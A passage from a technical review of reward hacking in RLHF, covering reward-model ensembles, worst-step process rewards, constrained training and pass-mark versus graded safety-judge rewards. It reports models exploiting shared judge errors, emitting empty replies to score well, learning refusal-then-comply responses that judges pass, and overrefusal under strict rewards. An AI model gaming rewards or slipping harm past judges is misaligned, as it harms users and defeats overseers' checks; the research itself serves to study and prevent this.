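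Hahami and colleagues also show that uncertainty weighting with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ approximates this formula, and matches it exactly if the scores are normally distributed. The approximation fails badly when one score is extreme. It gives the second answer $-1.52$, although no model scored that answer below 1.0. They still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. For scores like those in the table, the soft minimum seems better.

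### When every model makes the same mistake

Write each model's score as $q + c + u_i$, where $q$ is the true quality of the response, $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_i$ is the model's own error. Then

$$\min_i\,(q + c + u_i) = q + c + \min_i u_i$$

Taking the lowest score, like averaging the scores, does not reduce an error that every member of the ensemble shares. An ensemble therefore helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

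Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the members' training affects this. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. For each task and size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more when choosing the best of many responses. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, two reward models chose different summaries from a set of 16 in 60% of cases if they came from different pretraining runs, and in 43% if they came from the same one.

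Ensembles with different pretraining also gave better results. The table shows how often the chosen response beat an ordinary response from the same policy, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 (%) | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Same pretraining, lowest | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
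| Different pretraining, lowest | 88.3 | 79.2 |

The minimum beat a single model but did worse than the mean in every comparison here except with smaller reward models on summaries, where it came out slightly ahead. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were tiny and often trained on noisy labels. Their noise also came from flipping labels at random, and an ensemble can remove random errors but not the systematic errors that human annotators may share.

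The clearest shared errors appeared during reinforcement learning. Policies trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, but the share reached roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members, each used alone. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and avoided numerical errors by leaving out numbers.

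These ensembles had different pretraining and used the mean score. Taking the minimum might have reduced the lists a little, since two of the five members rewarded them less, but it offers no protection where all five models score a bad response highly. If the annotators rarely recognised some kind of harmful advice, every reward model trained on their labels could score it highly. The minimum would then reward the harmful advice, however many models of the same kind were added, and their agreement would make the score look reliable.

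Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its models share if that error varies between responses. If the true quality of a response were one point lower and every model's error one point higher, the scores would be the same. Developers therefore can't tell the fourth answer in the first table from an excellent one by its scores. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human check or a program that can verify the answer.

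They also express correlation as a loss of independent models. If $J$ models have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as precise as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 and an unlimited number are worth only 2. In one of their tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5.

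Their comparison of rules used scores from five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the minimum score gave a correct answer for 13 problems, and choosing by the mean gave one for 12. This is weak evidence about which rule is better, because the model that wrote the answers was correct on only 3% of attempts.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if developers average $n$ reward models drawn from the same training process, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the biased target. The theorem covers only the mean, but the formula above for the minimum implies that taking the lowest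 score has a similar problem.

Choosing models from different developers should reduce the correlation, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the average score from four language models of different families. The model's accuracy on school mathematics rose at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising. One of the four was the model being trained, which may have made the reward easier to exploit. Taking the lowest score instead of the average might have delayed the decline, but the experiment didn't include this.

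### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Training can also use the lowest score among the steps of a single response. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step a return equal to its own score plus all later ones, sometimes with the later ones discounted.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this sum encourages reward hacking. Steps that describe a plan tend to score well, while steps that carry it out can contain errors. Their model learned to keep planning without solving the problem. Their alternative, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step, $w$. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ among $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

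$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it. Later steps get nothing because they don't affect the minimum.

To use this with existing training code, which adds up rewards, PURE first reweights the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The worst step's weight is $e^{(r_i - r_w)/T}$ times that of any other step $i$. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so the worst step keeps its full score and all the others drop to zero. Adding up the rewards from step $t$ onwards then gives $r_w$ if the worst step is still to come and zero if it has passed, which is the return defined above. The experiments used $T = 0.1$. Here are the returns for an invented solution with a serious error in step 3 and a smaller one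 in step 5:

| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, strict minimum | Return, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.59 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.01 |

Summing the scores strongly rewards the first step of a solution that goes wrong. Taking the minimum removes that incentive, but it barely penalizes the error in step 5. Even if step 5 had scored $-0.5$, nearly as bad as the worst step, its return would be only $-0.13$.

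The signal can also have the wrong sign. PURE subtracts a baseline, which is the sum of the returns over all tokens in the other responses to the same problem, divided by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens per response. If those responses had 500 tokens each and an average return of $-0.5$, the baseline would be about $-0.03$. Step 5 would then have an advantage of about $+0.02$, so training would make the error slightly more likely.

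Correcting only the worst step is probably a minor problem in mathematics, because a later error often follows from an earlier one, and once the model stops making the worst error, training corrects the next worst. It works less well for an agent that takes several unrelated harmful actions in one task. If the agent deletes a backup and later sends private data to a stranger, training corrects only the lower-scoring action until that action becomes rare. Applying a separate penalty to every step below a safety threshold would avoid this.

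Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both kinds of return. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%. The table shows the best checkpoints from the other runs:

| Training | Average on five tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores with the minimum | 49.3 |
| Step scores with the minimum, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

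On the MATH-500 test, the runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as the run with final answers alone in about 30% as many training steps. The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from one competition test, AMC23. On the other four tests, the three trained models' averages are within a point of each other.

Training collapsed with the sum, which is good evidence that the minimum makes training on step scores more stable. Part of the difference may be due to scale, though, because a sum over many steps can be much larger than a minimum and so produce larger updates at the same learning rate.

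Taking the minimum only delayed the reward hacking. At training step 270 of the run that used step scores alone, accuracy fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. In this kind of failure, the model wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. The minimum may add to the problem, since an extra step can lower it but never raise it, so a short, empty reply is a safe way to score well. Checking the final answers for 10% of the problems prevented this failure.

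Later results suggest that the quality of the step scores matters at least as much as taking the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reused PURE's method with new process reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with one trained in the standard way on labelled steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a similar softmax weighting to train a process reward model from final answers alone, and still lists reward hacking as an open problem for reinforcement learning with such models.

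### Stopping where a reward becomes unreliable

All these methods train the policy to raise the reward for as long as training lasts. Developers can instead decide in advance how far to trust each reward model and stop raising its score at that point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define a reward model's "proxy point" as the score above which further increases make the real results worse.

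They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of a human reply, and the other whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

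The two rewards are correlated, so the best stopping point for both together differed from the points found separately. To locate it, the team fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from these runs and took its highest point. They then trained new policies to stay as close as possible to the original model while meeting a threshold $\theta_i$ for each reward. Two versions worked well:

$$J_i(\theta) \ge \theta_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_i(\theta) = \theta_i$$

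where $J_i(\theta)$ is the average of reward $i$ under the policy. Each reward has its own multiplier, as the cost does in Safe RLHF. In the first version, the multiplier falls once the reward passes its threshold, so training largely stops pushing on it. In the second, the multiplier can become negative, and training then brings the reward back down.

Both versions scored higher in evaluation than PPO with fixed reward weights, even though the team tuned those weights over as many runs as it used to find the thresholds. The version with exact targets did slightly better at the end, possibly because the intent reward drifted past its threshold in the other version. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained policy was also more stable than the PPO policy.

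The best evidence comes from moving the thresholds. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. When they were raised by 10%, the policy went past the useful range and also did worse. Thresholds that accounted for the correlation between the rewards worked better than thresholds found for each reward separately.

This is the strongest case for using a gate as protection. A PPO clip removes a token's gradient because its probability has changed a lot, whether or not the change was good. Here, the developers close the gate because they have measured that more reward makes the results worse, and closing it earlier or later was less effective in the experiment. The evidence is limited to one small model, one task and two simple rewards, with automatic measures instead of human ratings.

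The method also needs some access to the true goal. Moskovitz and colleagues reduce the training required by adjusting the thresholds during a single run and occasionally checking the evaluation score. This worked well, but they caution that the range of reasonable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near good values. For a language model, the checks could be human ratings of a sample of responses.

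A threshold on a safety reward needs more care. At the proxy point, the reward model is no longer a useful guide, and some responses may still be harmful. If 5% of them are, further training would mostly teach the policy to exploit the reward model, but stopping leaves the 5% uncorrected until developers supply a better signal, such as new human labels. The threshold also applies to an average, which can hide individual failures. A minimum requirement seems better for safety than an exact target, which would penalise a policy that had really become safer than the threshold required.

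Newer work on agents supports stopping training on an unreliable reward partway through. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learned to edit videos with rewards for good intermediate steps and for the finished result. When the weight on the step rewards was fixed, they kept rising after update 30 while the reward for results fell, because the model kept gathering evidence and often never finished. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The model then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on results alone, so the step rewards added little to the final score even when they were phased out in time.

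## A pass mark against a graded score from a safety judge

Many safety judges return the probability that a response is harmful. Developers can subtract this probability from 1 to get a graded reward, or they can set a pass mark, so that every response below a certain probability earns 1 and every other response earns 0. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models both ways and measured how much harm the judge let through. Their study is the closest so far to a direct test of whether harmful responses collect where training doesn't correct them.

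### The judge and its confidence gate

Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev takes a question with a list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text (Tang and Zheng, 2026, *Typed Decision Models*). This makes it fast and cheap.

Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether a response contained harmful content. If Jev assigns probability $p$ to "yes", its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A confidence gate accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the response to a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of the accepted verdicts on 100 labelled examples were correct. The gate therefore passes a response as safe if $p$ is at most 0.07, flags it as harmful if $p$ is at least 0.93, and sends everything in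 between to the stronger judge.

Such a gate can work well. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to choose the better of two responses and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

The weakness is that the first judge can confidently call a harmful response safe, so the stronger judge never sees it. Before any training, Jev made 30 of these confident misses on 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. It didn't confidently flag any harmless responses. At the same rate of uncertain verdicts, the open safety classifiers Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard had 29 and 33 confident misses. Each also missed about half of Jev's 30, whereas independent errors would have produced only about three shared misses. Safety judges therefore share many of their errors, as the reward models in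 an ensemble do. Rao (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, similarly found that cheap language models repeated Jev's most confident errors more than 85% of the time.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses but would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

### Judge error and a missing gradient

A confident miss is an error by the judge, which gives a harmful response a high reward. A pass mark can cause a different problem even when the judge ranks every response correctly. Here are four invented responses to one prompt, with the advantages that GRPO would compute:

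| Probability of harm | Graded reward | Advantage | Reward with a pass mark at 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −1.38 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.43 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.52 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | +1.28 | 1 | +0.58 |

With the pass mark, training favours the response with a 40% chance of harm as strongly as the one with a 4% chance.

The graded reward can even correct some harmful answers that Jev confidently passes. Suppose seven refusals have a $p$ of 0.01 and one harmful answer has a $p$ of 0.05. Jev passes all eight, so with the pass mark they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. The graded rewards are 0.99 for the refusals and 0.95 for the harmful answer, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the harmful answer gets an advantage of $-2.65$.

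This correction depends on the judge scoring the harmful answer slightly worse than the refusals. If the judge ranks them the wrong way round, a graded reward trains the model towards the harmful answer. Tang and Zheng note that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never fall below 0.01, so a harmful answer can tie with a refusal at the lowest value.

### Six rewards and two measures

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. About 40% of the prompts were harmful. On the rest, which were borderline or harmless, the reward discouraged refusals. Each batch gave only one update, so PPO's clip had no effect. The runs used six kinds of reward:

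| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama runs | Qwen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's graded score | 5 | 2 |
| Jev's graded score, plus a helpfulness reward on the other prompts | 2 | 2 |
| Jev with a pass mark at 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdict when Jev is uncertain, otherwise Jev's graded score | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdict on every response | 2 | 2 |
| WildGuard's graded score | 2 | 0 |

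Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled responses as harmful or not. Their labels served only as references for measurement and did not affect the reward. Qwen3Guard was the main reference.

Lee and colleagues measured the share and the amount of passed harm. The share is the fraction of harmful responses that the training judge confidently passes. The amount is the number of those confident misses divided by all responses to harmful prompts, so

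$$\text{amount} = \text{rate of harmful responses} \times \text{share}$$

The share of harmful responses that a judge passes can rise while the number it passes falls. In one Llama run with Jev's graded score, 1,030 of every 10,000 responses to harmful prompts were harmful during the first 50 steps, and Jev confidently passed about 148 of them, or 14.3%. In the second half of training, 300 per 10,000 were harmful and Jev confidently passed about 54, or 18.1%. Training had removed detected harm faster than missed harm, so the share rose while the number passed fell by almost two thirds. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration", and use "escape" for a statistically significant rise in the number passed.

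### Results with the pass mark

These are the changes in six Llama runs from the first 50 steps to steps 150–299, with Qwen3Guard as the reference:

| Reward | Harmful responses (%) | Share passed (%) | Amount passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, graded | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Jev, pass mark | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
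| | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |
| WildGuard, graded | 8.8 → 0.4 | 3.1 → 55.2 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| | 10.1 → 0.6 | 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.16 → 0.21 |

Across both models, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's graded score, with or without the helpfulness reward, and the fall was significant in seven. With gpt-oss as the reference, it fell in 10 of the 11. In both runs that used the pass mark, the amount rose significantly with Qwen3Guard as the reference, which meets the criterion for escape. It also rose in both with gpt-oss as the reference.

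A result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) may explain why the graded reward didn't lead to escape. The paper proves, for a simplified policy, that wrongly rewarding a response has little effect on training if the model rarely produces it. Confident misses made up less than 2% of responses early in the graded Jev runs. Refusals were common and also scored well, so the model could easily earn a high reward without exploiting Jev's errors.

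Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the escape. HarmBench attacks succeeded against the original Llama model 28.7% of the time. After training with the pass mark, they succeeded 16.3% and 16.7% of the time in the two runs, which looks like an improvement. Training with the graded score and the helpfulness reward gave the lowest rates, 1.7% and 3.3%. Another judge also preferred the answers from these two runs to the original model's in 59.4% and 53.2% of comparisons.

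The graded score without the helpfulness reward ended at 4.0% and 15.3% in the two seeds, so it was clearly safer than the pass mark in only one of them. The second seed had been at 1.3% just 100 steps earlier, so the results depend heavily on the checkpoint.

### Graded scores can still reward the judge's errors

In the WildGuard runs, passed harm barely changed when Qwen3Guard judged the responses. When gpt-oss judged them, passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. No human checked them, but if gpt-oss was right, the model had learned a kind of harmful response that WildGuard passed and Qwen3Guard, the main reference, mostly missed. The reward was graded, so a pass mark can't explain the rise.

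Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a clearer case in school mathematics. A small model was trained on graded scores from a language model that judged whether the solutions looked correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger, 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it had started. Correct answers were probably much harder for this model to produce than refusals were for Llama, which would make the judge's errors an easier source of reward.

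### How much of the passed harm was real

The reference judges make errors too. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the version and setting used here an F1 score of 77.3 on WildGuardTest, a set of human-labelled responses. F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one score, where 100 is best. Jev scored 76.8 on nearly the same data, so the main reference was hardly more accurate than the judge it was used to check.

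Two annotators therefore labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with Jev's graded score. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of the 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The measured amount counts only responses that Qwen3Guard labels unsafe. Two of the 18 such responses in the sample were harmful, so the real amount could be about a ninth of the measured one.

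The annotators also found two harmful responses among those that Jev and Qwen3Guard had both called safe, which corresponds to about 0.1% of that much larger group. In these runs, the measure may have left out about as much real harm as it counted, though each estimate rests on just two responses. The annotators often disagreed, and they never both marked the same confident miss as harmful.

A stronger judge would not have helped much. The audit contained ten confident misses whose final human label was harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one.

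The study's most serious gap is that its audit didn't include the pass-mark runs. In those runs, the share of responses Qwen3Guard flagged as harmful rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. If only a ninth of those additional responses were truly harmful, the real rise was about 0.2 points. But that fraction may differ under another reward, and it could also have changed during training.

The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, and according to gpt-oss there was no significant change on those prompts. But they made up only about a tenth of the harmful prompts. On the rest, the rise was 1.1 and 1.2 points, which was not significant but accounts for roughly two thirds of the total increase, so the problem may extend beyond health advice.

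### Why a pass mark might let harm through

The simplest explanation is that every response below the pass mark earns the full reward, so lowering its harm score further does not increase the reward. The graded reward keeps increasing as the harm score falls.

Lee and colleagues don't test this explanation. They never report how the harm scores of harmful responses changed during training, and they compare only a pass mark and a graded score, with no reward of three or five levels in between. With a pass mark at 0.5, the explanation predicts that harmful responses should collect anywhere below 0.5, but the reported amount counts only those below 0.07. A direct test would record the scores of harmful responses throughout training, then repeat the run with a different pass mark. If the explanation is right, the range where they collect should move with the mark.

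They point instead to the number of groups with equal rewards. On Llama's harmful prompts, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of groups with the pass mark and in 70–75% with the graded score, so the graded score gave the model three to four times as many groups to learn from. They also call the pass mark's remaining signals oversized, because rewards within those groups had a standard deviation of about 0.41, against 0.06 for the graded score. This is doubtful, because GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in size.

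GRPO's normalisation probably also helped the graded score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy gradient training is slow when a reward barely separates the likely responses, even if it ranks them perfectly. The theory doesn't include GRPO's normalisation, which compensates for small differences in reward.

A missing gradient would explain why harmful responses persist, but not why the confident misses became more common. Something else must have pushed the model towards them, possibly the training on the other 60% of prompts, where refusing lowered the reward. In the pass-mark runs, refusals of safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark fell from 8.0% to 4.8% and 2.8%. If this greater willingness to answer spread to harmful prompts, the graded reward would have counteracted it more often than the pass mark did. This explanation fits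 the results, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

The comparison is also small, because Lee and colleagues ran the pass mark with only two seeds on one 8-billion-parameter model. In a partial check on Qwen, using GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdicts, the amount of passed harm fell slightly in both runs. So there is moderate evidence that a pass mark caused escape on Llama, but weak evidence that pass marks generally do so.

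### When a pass mark works better

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the proposed mechanism in a task with an exact score. Models drew boxes around objects in images, and the reward was either the exact overlap with the correct box or a pass for reaching 50% or 75% overlap. All versions placed about 78% of boxes correctly when the test required 50% overlap. When the test required more overlap than a model's own pass mark, that model did worse than the one trained on exact overlap, and sampling more attempts during training did not help. The training methods for the two kinds of reward also differed somewhat, but the pattern is what one would expect if a pass mark gives a model no incentive to improve beyond it.

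A pass mark improved factual accuracy more than a graded reward did in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). With the pass mark, Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 only if a checker found no conflict between its whole response and a set of retrieved documents. This cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a graded reward, the percentage of claims that the documents supported, cut it to 40.6%. The graded reward also taught the model to add irrelevant facts and make vague statements. The model's score on a test of general answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the graded reward, and to 53.9 with the pass mark.

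These results are compatible with the safety study, because its pass mark allows far more error than the factual check does. A single detected conflict fails the factual check, so responses that pass contain little detectable error. Jev's pass mark accepts a response with a 49% chance of being harmful. When Chen and colleagues turned their graded score into a pass mark at 0.5, answer quality again fell, so the yes-or-no form alone does not explain why their reward worked.

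A strict pass mark in safety training can make a model refuse far more often. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 only if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer fully safe. In the mode without visible reasoning, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals cut the refusal rate to 5.3%, but the share of safe responses fell to 86.5%.
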